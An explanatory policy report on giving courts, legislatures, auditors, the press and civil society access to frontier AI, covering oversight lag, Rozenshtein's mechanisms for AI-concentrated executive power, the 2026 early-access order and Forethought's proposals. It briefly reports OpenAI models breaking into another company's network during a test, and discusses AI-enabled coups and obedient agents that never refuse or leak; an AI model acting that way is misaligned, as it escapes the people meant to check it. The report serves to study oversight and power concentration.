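# Giving Courts, Legislatures, the Press and Civil Society Access to Frontier AI

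## What oversight institutions do and what access to AI means

Oversight institutions are the courts, legislatures, audit offices, news organisations and civil society groups that check those who hold power. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not yet released to the public. Governments and large companies are adopting these models quickly, and some researchers fear that oversight institutions will fall behind. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries around the speed at which people work, and may fail against organisations with vast AI workforces. One remedy she proposes is to give the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists access to frontier AI, so that the executive is not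 the only branch of government that has it.

The effect of giving an oversight institution access to AI would depend on the institution and on the kind of access. A parliamentary committee that can subpoena documents but has no time to read them needs different help from a newspaper that has the time but can't compel anyone to hand documents over.

### How each institution checks power

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough. An agency that posts its spending online has been open, but nobody has held it to account until a particular body examines what it posted. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens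 thinks they do, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates answering to a forum from merely informing it. The sanction can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens counts the damage that ruined her public image as a consequence too.

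Legislatures question officials, approve spending and write laws. The US Congress can define what an agency may spend money on, raise or cut its budget, and forbid particular expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, ranks this budget process among Congress's most effective forms of oversight. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or hand over documents.

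Courts decide whether an official or a company acted within the law. They can order the parties to produce evidence, and their judgments are binding. But they rule only on cases that others bring, so someone else has to notice a wrong and have the means to sue or prosecute.

Audit offices trace public money and report on whether officials spent it lawfully and well. Their international association, INTOSAI, says in its Lima and Mexico Declarations that they need unrestricted access to information, the freedom to decide what to publish and when, and a way to follow up on their recommendations. They also need independence, because an audit office that the executive or the legislature can interfere with cannot use its powers effectively, according to the IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023). Even an independent office usually cannot enforce its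 own advice. Bovens describes how the auditors expose the waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

The press has no formal authority. It publishes information that readers, voters and other institutions can act on. Civil society groups (campaign organisations, watchdogs, legal charities) monitor officials and companies over long periods, file complaints and bring lawsuits.

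These institutions rely on one another. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms", and the Congressional Research Service still uses their model. In police patrols, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, as it does in annual budget hearings. With fire alarms, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine official decisions and complain about them, and then it responds. Outsiders can watch far more, and in more depth, than legislators could by themselves, but the legislature learns only about the problems that somebody is able to report. Giving AI to parliaments without also giving it to reporters and campaign groups would therefore improve police patrols and do little for fire alarms.

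### The four steps of oversight

The Congressional Research Service plans an oversight project around three questions: which issue deserves attention, how to get the information, and what to do with it. Bovens likewise has three stages, from giving an account through questioning to judgement. Neither scheme treats the reading and checking of material as a step of its own, and that is the work in which AI makes the most obvious difference. It is more useful here to divide oversight into four steps:

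1. learning that something happened;
2. obtaining the records;
3. analysing them;
4. forcing a consequence.

In a 2014 case involving the US Veterans Health Administration, several institutions each did part of the oversight. CNN and other outlets reported long waits for care at the agency's hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, an internal watchdog with a legal right to the department's records, reviewed the deaths, waiting times and scheduling practices at the Phoenix hospital system. Members of both parties in Congress then opened investigations, and Congress passed a law to address the main findings.

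AI can help oversight institutions learn facts faster when those facts leave public traces. A model can check procurement notices, company filings and official gazettes every day and flag anything unusual, which few newsrooms could pay people to do. Other facts leave no public trace. During the Watergate investigation of the 1970s, the White House adviser John Dean testified to a Senate committee that President Nixon might have had a taping system in the Oval Office. Committee staff followed this up, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed it. Discovering the tapes, which helped end Nixon's presidency, required witnesses and a committee that was already asking questions.

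*Obtaining records* depends mainly on legal powers. A model can draft a precise request, or compare what an agency delivered with what it ought to hold and list the gaps, but it cannot make a reluctant agency deliver. The Congressional Research Service points out that even a subpoena is only as effective as its enforcement, and Congress's two main ways of enforcing one both depend on another branch of government. Congress can refer a defiant witness for criminal prosecution, but the executive branch controls the prosecutors and claims discretion over whether to proceed. Congress can also ask a court to rule that the witness must comply.

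Many legislators cannot issue a subpoena. Almost every House committee chair can, while chairs of most Senate committees also need the consent of the senior opposition member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Ordinary members and the minority party have to ask for voluntary cooperation, and access to even the best AI model would not change that.

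*Analysing* is the stage at which oversight institutions run short of labour. The Congressional Research Service names members' and staff's time as a scarce resource that shapes which investigations go ahead and how broad they are. Expertise is also scarce. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts the team that gives Congress technology assessments at little more than a hundred people. Language models can read, translate, sort and cross-check documents quickly and in bulk, so institutions that have the records but not the staff time to analyse them stand to gain the most, provided somebody can check the results.

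*Forcing a consequence* depends on political will or, in the courts, on law. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, report that congressional committees give less of their attention to the executive branch when the president's party controls the chamber. Committees have the same oversight tools in those years but are less willing to use them.

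Even willing overseers may achieve only modest results. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, by the political scientists Ban and Hill, examines whether hearings and other oversight efforts reduce improper payments, the money that US agencies wrongly pay to contractors and clients. Congress has tried to reduce these payments since the early 2000s. Hearings did lead to fewer of them, but the effect was small relative to the problem. Improper payments are a dull, chronic failing, and a scandal in which veterans died may push an agency to change much more. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that better-informed hearings will change much on their own.

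AI therefore acts directly on learning and analysing, and only indirectly on the other two steps. The indirect effect may be real, since a request that names the exact file is harder for an agency to brush off, and a documented pattern is harder for a minister to deny than an anecdote. But where the main obstacle is a closed archive or an indifferent majority, faster reading mostly adds to the backlog of unanswered requests and findings that no one acts on.

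### Using a model and inspecting one

*User access* means being able to use an AI model as a tool for one's own work. An audit office has user access when its staff can use a model to search a hundred thousand invoices for duplicate payments. *Inspection access* means being able to examine an AI system itself, through its logs, training records, internals or tests. An investigator has inspection access when she can read the logs of a benefits agency's AI system to find out why it rejected certain claims. Having one kind of access does not provide the other, so a newspaper can use a chatbot for years and learn very little about how its developer trained it.

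*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that an investigator's access determines, before anything else, what kind of investigation is possible. Black-box access shows only the model's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and is usually all an outside regulator has when arriving after an incident. White-box access adds the model's internals, training data and development process, all of which normally only the developer has.

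Sources define "grey-box" access, which lies between black-box and white-box access, in different ways, so a promise of it means little unless it specifies what is included. *AI Forensics* uses the term for the records of a system in use, such as logs, standing instructions and traces of what an AI agent did, but not the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of those internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, training data and company documents in a separate "outside-the-box" category.

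Charnock and colleagues add that an inspector needs information about the model and time to evaluate it, as well as access to the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2025. Deeper access also creates risks, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or carry out a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, controlled interfaces and safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks.

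Anyone with a budget can buy user access to a released model, but inspection access requires the developer's consent or a law that compels it. At the start of 2026, inspection access depended mostly on consent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators relied on the developers' discretion and often could make only black-box queries.

### Levels of user access

User access also varies widely. In the table, a vendor is a company that supplies a model or a product built on one, and weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.

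| Level | What the institution can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Staff type questions and upload documents by hand | A subscription |
| Agentic tool | Staff hand over a whole task, and the system opens files, runs code or sends messages on its own | Permissions inside the institution's computer systems, and someone to supervise |
| Programmatic access | The institution's own software sends requests to the model, for instance one for each of a million records | Programmers, and payment by volume |
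| Access before public release | Staff work with a model that the public cannot yet get | An agreement with the developer |
| Weights on its own computers | The institution runs and adapts the model without a vendor in between | Hardware, skilled staff, and a developer willing to part with the weights |

Agentic tools do different work from chat products and can go wrong in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, adapt during tasks with many uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". A clerk who asks a chatbot for a summary can compare it with the document, but a clerk who gives an agent free access to a case file has to find out afterwards what it did there.

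The levels of access in the table are not strictly ordered. A developer might offer an unreleased model through an ordinary chat window. A court with sealed files might prefer a weaker model on its own machines, because the documents then never leave the building and no vendor can withdraw the service. To run a model this way, an institution would usually choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download.

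Access also depends on computing budget, which descriptions of access easily leave out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which a system gets more computing power while it works on an answer and so solves harder problems. A larger budget also pays for more copies of a model. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that whoever has the computing power can multiply an AI workforce almost at once, which no employer can do with people. Suppose a ministry and the committee that oversees it have equal access on paper because both have the same model. The ministry runs ten thousand copies around the clock and lets each one reason at length, while the committee has twelve subscriptions with a daily limit. Hadshar therefore wants computing power, as well as models, to be more widely spread.

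### Misuse, misalignment and power concentration

Three dangers recur in arguments about who should have access to frontier AI. *Misuse* means that people use an AI system to do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Power concentration* means that a small group gains control that other people and institutions can no longer check.

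Misalignment and power concentration need different remedies. An AI system that obeys a general planning a coup is not misaligned with the general, so making AI more obedient would not reduce the danger and could increase it. Sharing the capability might help, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that developers share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders.

The central tension is that spreading a capability weakens any monopoly on it but also makes it available to more people, some of them careless or hostile. The problem is worst when model weights can be downloaded, because misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report.

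The danger an access scheme adds is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A court that buys a public chat subscription adds almost no risk, but it also doesn't narrow the gap with a government that has better models. Access to an unreleased model could close that gap, but each additional user might leak the capability or abuse it.

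## Why oversight might fall behind AI-equipped governments and firms

*Oversight lag* is the gap that opens when governments and companies gain capacity from AI faster than the institutions that oversee them. The argument that such a lag is coming has three premises: AI multiplies the decisions and documents an agency can produce, it replaces staff who might have refused an order or told a reporter about it, and agencies get it before their overseers do. Any of these premises could turn out false while the others hold. For example, a ministry could double its output with AI but keep all its staff, who could still refuse orders or talk to reporters.

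### Volume, loyalty and timing

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. With the same staff, an office could watch a hundred times as much footage and act on more of what it sees, which would give courts and inspectors more actions to review. But the agency might instead do the same work with fewer people, in which case the number of decisions would stay the same and there would be fewer potential witnesses.

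*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that officials sometimes refuse to carry out a president's orders. The law protects officials who refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute those who do break it, and many officials have moral limits of their own. An AI agent has none of these motives unless somebody builds them in, and the paper predicts that governments will build for obedience. Obedient agents also wouldn't leak. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed because employees disclosed them. Officials who understand this may give their most controversial work to AI agents.

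Commercial models already refuse some requests, though, occasionally at bad moments. Five senators describe one case in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in August. OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test in July 2026. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work. But developers decide what their models refuse, and a government without a developer's cooperation can retrain and run an open-weight model.

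O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI gives an advantage to whoever can concentrate it. Data centres and model weights are easier to bring under one command than the skills of millions of people. A president heads a single organisation with far more programmes to automate than a court or legislature has. Congress has hundreds of members who rarely agree on what they want. AI's speed also makes a head start more valuable. A judge can halt an unlawful programme that takes months to organise, but if software finishes it in a day, the people harmed can only sue afterwards, and winning damages from the federal government is hard. They may not know whom to sue, since an AI system acting online need not reveal which agency runs it.

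### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein's lecture is about presidential power in general, including how a president could escape oversight. He describes five ways AI could concentrate authority in the White House, and he thinks all five are possible with AI tools that exist now or will exist within the next few years.

Emergency powers have been tolerable because emergencies used to end. If foreign states can use AI to attack power grids and banks continually, a president can claim a permanent emergency. Courts usually defer when presidents invoke national security, and the United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in effect.

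*Perfect enforcement* would remove the leniency that exists because prosecutors and agencies lack the staff to pursue every violation and must choose their cases. Rozenshtein imagines a Homeland Security system that identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that officials would ignore most minor offences, so full enforcement would punish people more severely than legislators intended. Courts might still uphold it, since treating identical violations identically looks fair.

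A government can use *information dominance* to influence the public. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and AI makes that speech almost free to produce. During a scandal, an administration could send every voter a personalized message arguing that the congressional investigation threatens something that voter cares about.

Rozenshtein takes the idea of a *national security black box* from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, who calls it a "double black box". One box is the AI system, which even its designers can't fully explain, and the other is the secret government programme that uses it. Congress depends on the executive for information about both. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a military AI detects an intrusion into the electrical grid and knocks out the attacker's air defences within three minutes, and the president hears about it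 at breakfast while congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

The last mechanism is *control of the bureaucracy*. Under unitary executive theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president should direct everything the executive branch does. In practice, no one can direct nearly three million employees. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's presumed wishes. It could also generate a presidential position on matters the president has never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as a precedent. In 2025, it used Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email. With this kind of control, a president could use the other four powers in every agency at once.

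The mechanisms differ in how much they would hamper oversight. Perfect enforcement may be oppressive, but it would be hard to hide, because millions of people would know what had happened to them and many would complain. The black box and control of the bureaucracy would make abuses harder to discover, because the first hides the facts and the second silences insiders who might disclose them. Emergency powers and information dominance mainly weaken the last step of oversight, which is forcing a consequence. For example, a court with an excellent AI model could still defer to the president. Rozenshtein's legal precedents are real, but much of the rest of his argument is hypothetical, and he says he is surer of the diagnosis than of the cure.

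### A toy model of falling coverage

Some simple arithmetic shows how growing volume can weaken random checks. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 20 of them are related abuses, and reviewers read 500 decisions that they pick at random. Each abuse has a chance *c* of 500/10,000, or 5%, of landing in front of a reviewer. Assume that the draws are independent, so that reading one abuse makes it neither more nor less likely that reviewers read another. Then all *k* abuses escape with probability (1 − *c*)^*k*, and the chance of catching at least one is

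1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

With *c* at 5% and *k* at 20, this is about 64%. If the agency then adopts AI and makes 50,000 decisions a year while the reviewers still read 500, the share they cover drops to 1% and their chance of catching anything to 18%.

| Situation | Decisions | Reviewed | Share *c* | Abuses *k* | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 20 | 64% |
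| Only the agency has AI | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| AI triples the reviewers' capacity | 50,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 20 | 46% |
| AI raises it fivefold | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% | 20 | 64% |
| AI raises it tenfold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 20 | 88% |
| Only the agency has AI, and abuses grow too | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 100 | 63% |

Reviewers who can read three times as much recover over half of the loss, but they need to read five times as much to recover all of it. In the bottom row, where abuses grow as fast as decisions, the chance of catching at least one barely changes, but reviewers never see about 99 of the 100 abuses. The danger in this model is greatest when there are only a few serious abuses and the amount of routine work keeps growing.

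Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 abuses are in one office's files, and reviewers pick one office at random and read everything there, they catch all of them or none. The chance of catching any is then *c*, which is 5% before the agency adopts AI and 1% after. Independence is also doubtful when a model does the reviewing. Suppose a model reads all 50,000 decisions and recognises one abuse in ten. If its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of the 20 abuses about 88% of the time. But the abuses are related, so a model that misses one will probably miss the rest, and the chance falls towards 10%. False alarms also take up staff time. A tool that wrongly flags 2% of lawful decisions gives the staff about 1,000 cases to check, twice as many as they can read.

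The model may also be too pessimistic. When a single automated system makes all 50,000 decisions by the same rule, overseers don't have to sample the decisions. They can test the system on invented cases, and one test can expose a flaw that affects thousands of people. But they need inspection access to do this.

### How quickly governments are adopting AI

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that 41 US agencies reported for 2025. That is 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Just over half of the Justice Department's reported uses, 170 in all, support law enforcement.

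These figures are a poor measure of how many decisions AI makes, because one entry may be a transcription tool while another screens thousands of benefit claims. Agencies report their own uses, clearer instructions account for some of the growth, and the lists omit any AI use by DOGE. Among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were in the pilot stage or earlier. Brookings blames a shortage of technical staff, a cautious culture, slow purchasing, and budgets that agencies start planning a year and a half ahead. At least as of 2025, the executive branch had not yet moved ahead of its overseers.

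In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) also worries about slow adoption, but her concern is that the US government as a whole is falling behind private companies. She cites figures showing that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and she expects the gap to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use the next system better. A constant delay also puts an agency further behind as progress speeds up. If AI capability doubled every year, an agency that was always one year behind would always have half the leaders' capability, and the absolute gap would double annually.

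A government in that position would struggle to oversee companies. Regulators might not understand what AI developers and their systems were doing, and those developers could use their role as suppliers to evade scrutiny or shape policy. Vaintrob also warns that a government body that adopts AI early can handle more work, so it may take over other bodies' responsibilities even if no one planned a power grab.

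Slow AI adoption by agencies gives their overseers time, which partly weakens the concern that the executive will race ahead of Congress and the courts. But adoption is uneven. According to Vaintrob, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the part of government that outsiders find hardest to inspect was moving first. Courts and legislatures, like agencies, have old computers and cumbersome purchasing rules, and they may adopt AI even more slowly.

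Vaintrob favours governments starting early and moving steadily, by hiring technical staff, speeding up the purchase of vetted products, and building the capacity to test systems in-house. She sees risks in hurrying. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to steer decisions or reach sensitive data. Agencies might deploy unreliable systems where mistakes are catastrophic, such as military systems that could escalate a conflict. Rival states could see rapid adoption as a threat and speed up their own. But she thinks waiting is similarly risky, because an agency that delays until a crisis will automate in a rush, with less testing and less bargaining power over its suppliers. The same reasoning applies to overseers, since a court that rushes to buy an AI tool because the ministry has one takes on these risks with a smaller budget for testing.

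### The June 2026 order on early access

In 2026 the US executive arranged to get access to some of the strongest models before almost anyone else. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs security agencies to develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

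The order's purpose is cyber defence, and it allows for restrictions on how officials use the models, so it does not guarantee every civil servant a month's use of a better assistant. A presidential memorandum of 5 June goes further, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order encourages access, where appropriate, for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, but it does not mention Congress or the courts.

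On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including any newsroom or court that relied on them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. While they were in force, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice, even though the order calls the arrangement voluntary.

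Officials finished the framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. They planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), sources who had attended briefings said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. The order makes the test secret but not the framework. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government does not have to broadcast something merely because it is unclassified.

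In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the staff of a House committee a classified briefing on their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). It is less clear how much the administration has told Congress about the framework. The five senators who wrote on 3 August, all Democrats, asked the administration nine questions, including which officials make the decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They requested answers within 30 days and argued that the executive had to keep Congress "fully apprised" because Congress had delegated the export-control powers. In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the unreleased framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). The letters show that senators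 had to ask for basic facts about how the system works, but they don't prove that Congress learned nothing, since officials may have briefed members in private.

Civil society groups have had no more success. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked in September for the framework to be published. That month the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the process has no oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, citing national security, confidential business information and presidential privilege, among other grounds.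 *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists the records from the official index. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites encryption export rules as a precedent. For decades, these rules have publicly stated which strengths of encryption they cover, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret.

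Thirty days is a short head start, and the executive's influence over who gets access next could matter more. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations have access, and nobody has published the criteria for joining them. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election while denying it to the other's. Independent testing may not be much of a check either. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that staff at a nominally independent AI centre in the Commerce Department were reporting informally to the White House.

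### Secrecy, partisanship and overload

Anyone could read a seven-page framework in fifteen minutes without AI, but the executive refuses to release it, so the obstacle here is secrecy rather than a shortage of readers. Rozenshtein would create an inspector general for AI with clearance to see secret systems, and revive Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He concedes that secrecy and deference could defeat these remedies too. The government could classify its systems to escape other safeguards, and legislators and judges who understood AI well might still defer to the president.

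Partisan loyalty can also be an obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a Congress that follows party lines more than it defends its own powers, which fits the drop in committee scrutiny when the president's party controls a chamber. The senators who wrote in August were in the minority and could only ask, so the toy model fits them far less well than it fits an understaffed audit office.

AI could even make some abuses easier to prove. A minister's spoken order leaves no record, but instructions to an AI agent can leave a searchable log, if the law requires the agency to keep one and an overseer can get it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether governments could design their AI systems to send updates to congressional committees, comply with subpoenas automatically, or report wrongdoing. Systems designed this way would expose wrongdoing more reliably than human civil servants do. But the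 executive branch would have to accept that design or be forced to, and agencies' compliance with existing documentation rules is discouraging. They must describe the safeguards on their high-impact AI systems, yet according to Brookings, some of the required information is missing for more than 85% of the deployed ones.

Overload could also come from outside the agencies. A person who once needed a lawyer or a free weekend to write a complaint can have a chatbot draft one in minutes. A company under investigation can answer a simple question with thousands of pages. Courts and inspectors general would then have more to read even if no agency changed how it worked, and the share they could examine properly would fall, as in the toy model. Congress's fire alarms are especially vulnerable, because a real warning is hard to find among ten thousand plausible complaints. Watchdogs can also overload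 agencies. A group that sends an agency 500 automated requests for documents may wait longer for every answer, and it gives the agency a credible excuse for the delay. Overseers could use AI to filter what they receive, but someone would have to check what it discarded.

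## Who has proposed sharing frontier AI, with whom, and on what terms

The fullest proposal for sharing frontier AI comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report describes how a small group could use AI far stronger than the models of that time to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. One danger is that the group has capabilities nobody else can use. Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a leader who tries to remove checks and balances usually faces a long struggle with the people defending them. Denying those people similar AI could give the leader a big advantage. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he called the figure "very made up".

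### The same access as a head of state

Davidson and colleagues would share some AI capabilities more widely than others. They would limit AI that can develop weapons to a small number of users, with several government bodies supervising its use. AI that is good at hacking would go first to people who secure critical systems, and AI that can do AI research would go to the developer's employees and auditors. The public would usually have access to AI for general intellectual work and political strategy, which cover most of what a court or newsroom would want from a model. They doubt that sharing these skills widely would be catastrophic, but they think a politician with sole access to them might win elections by landslides or work out how to take power. They don't know how far AI will surpass people at this kind of work.

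If a developer does keep such a capability from the public, they want it to go to several independent "trusted actors", who would get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's own executives. These actors could include:

- the developer's board;
- a large number of its employees;
- auditors, regulators and evaluators;
- parts of the executive and the legislature, including people from several parties;
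- academics, journalists and campaign or watchdog groups;
- officials of international bodies and of foreign governments that are considered trustworthy.

Judges are not on this list, although Hadshar included the judiciary when she spoke to Qureshi eight months later.

The demand for equal access may matter more than who is on the list, because a committee with last year's model would still be outmatched by a president with this year's. Under the coup report's rule, opposition legislators would get a model on the same day as the White House. The June 2026 executive order instead gives the federal government a head start of up to 30 days. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

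Sorting access by capability is hard because a single general-purpose model can draft a legal brief, plan a campaign and break into a network. The June order selects models for early government access by their hacking ability, so Congress could wait longer for a model that is good at legal analysis because that model is also good at hacking. A developer could give legislators a version that refuses to hack, but it would then have to show that this version is otherwise as capable as the president's version.

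Where developers cannot share a capability, Davidson and colleagues want trusted actors to be able to monitor how others use it, and want several of these actors to receive the logs and transcripts. The actors could then inspect the capability's use but not use it themselves. A senator might learn from the logs that the president's staff had asked a model how to postpone an election, but she couldn't ask the same model how to stop them. The logs may also be harder to get than the model. The White House has already cited presidential privilege to withhold records about its AI framework, and it would probably do the same for transcripts of its own planning. The developer may also have no logs to share, because government contracts often forbid it to retain data, according to Forethought's post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, written after the June order.

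### Equal models and unequal computing power

Two institutions with the same model can get very different results from it if one can run many more copies. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system by 2030, if such systems come to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A president with a small fraction of that capacity could assign more AI analysts to one vote than a parliament has staff.

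Suppose a spending law contains a loophole that would let a president divert money, and a model has a 1% chance of finding it each time it searches. The White House can pay for 1,000 searches and a congressional committee can pay for 10. If the searches are independent, the White House will almost certainly find the loophole, while the committee has about a 10% chance. The committee could raise its chance to 95% with 300 searches, without matching the White House's budget. But it has to check every law the White House might exploit. If it spread 1,000 searches over 50 laws, at 20 searches per law, it would have only an 18% chance of finding any particular loophole. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things, so extra searches would probably help both sides less than in this example.

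Davidson and colleagues recognise that one side can keep strategic capabilities to itself when it has most of the computing power. For AI research, they recommend that no small group get much more computing power than everyone else. For political strategy, they rely more on rules about use, such as training AI to follow only orders that fit an institution's official purpose. They also want developers to disclose who is using their models and with how much computing power. A legislature could at least learn from these disclosures how far behind it is.

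### Training, tools and technical staff

The proposals in Forethought's 2026 post are more modest than equal access. To help legislators and judges understand AI systems and use them more, it suggests training, custom tools, and fellowships that bring in technical experts, such as those run by the US organisation TechCongress. It also recommends demonstrating to lawmakers what AI can do and giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine AI in national security. Other proposals concern automatic logs and alerts about the government's own AI systems.

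The post also favours reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* similarly argues for giving Congress and state attorneys general independent technical experts. Congress now often relies on industry lobbyists and the executive branch, whom it is supposed to question, for its understanding of AI.

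These proposals need the least permission of any. A committee can train its staff and buy a released model without a special agreement with the developer, and a court can hire an engineer who knows whether an agency's claim that it can't retrieve a log is true. But training gives nobody a right to see a secret system, and an institution that buys only released models will always get new ones later than the White House.

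Congress may soon have more reason to use its powers. The post's argument depended on the possibility that the opposition would win control of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). From January they will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas, whereas before their senators could only write letters. This incentive lasts only as long as government stays divided. Permanent technical staff could outlast it, but Congress can also cut those staff, as it did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

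### A veto for Congress

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve the executive's most dangerous AI systems before anyone uses them. The Senate already confirms the heads of departments. If a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, O'Keefe argues, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of who runs it. He also thinks Congress cannot write rules in advance for every choice that goes into building an AI system, but can judge a particular system when it sees one. The process would have four stages:

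1. Congress names "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. It bans AI in these areas by default, with exceptions for low-risk types of system and for testing.
3. Agencies develop a prototype with generous funding, and the president sends Congress a proposal that covers the model, its safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
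4. After negotiations, Congress passes an ordinary law that approves this one system. The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

O'Keefe's default ban would reverse the effect of gridlock. At present, an agency can often deploy a system unless Congress stops it, but under the ban the agency would have to wait for Congress to act. Approval could take a long time, even for useful systems, since only 27 bills became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock 2026, *Radical Optionality*). O'Keefe concedes that gridlock is a reasonable worry, but he expects an automated executive branch to be a disaster without much stronger oversight.

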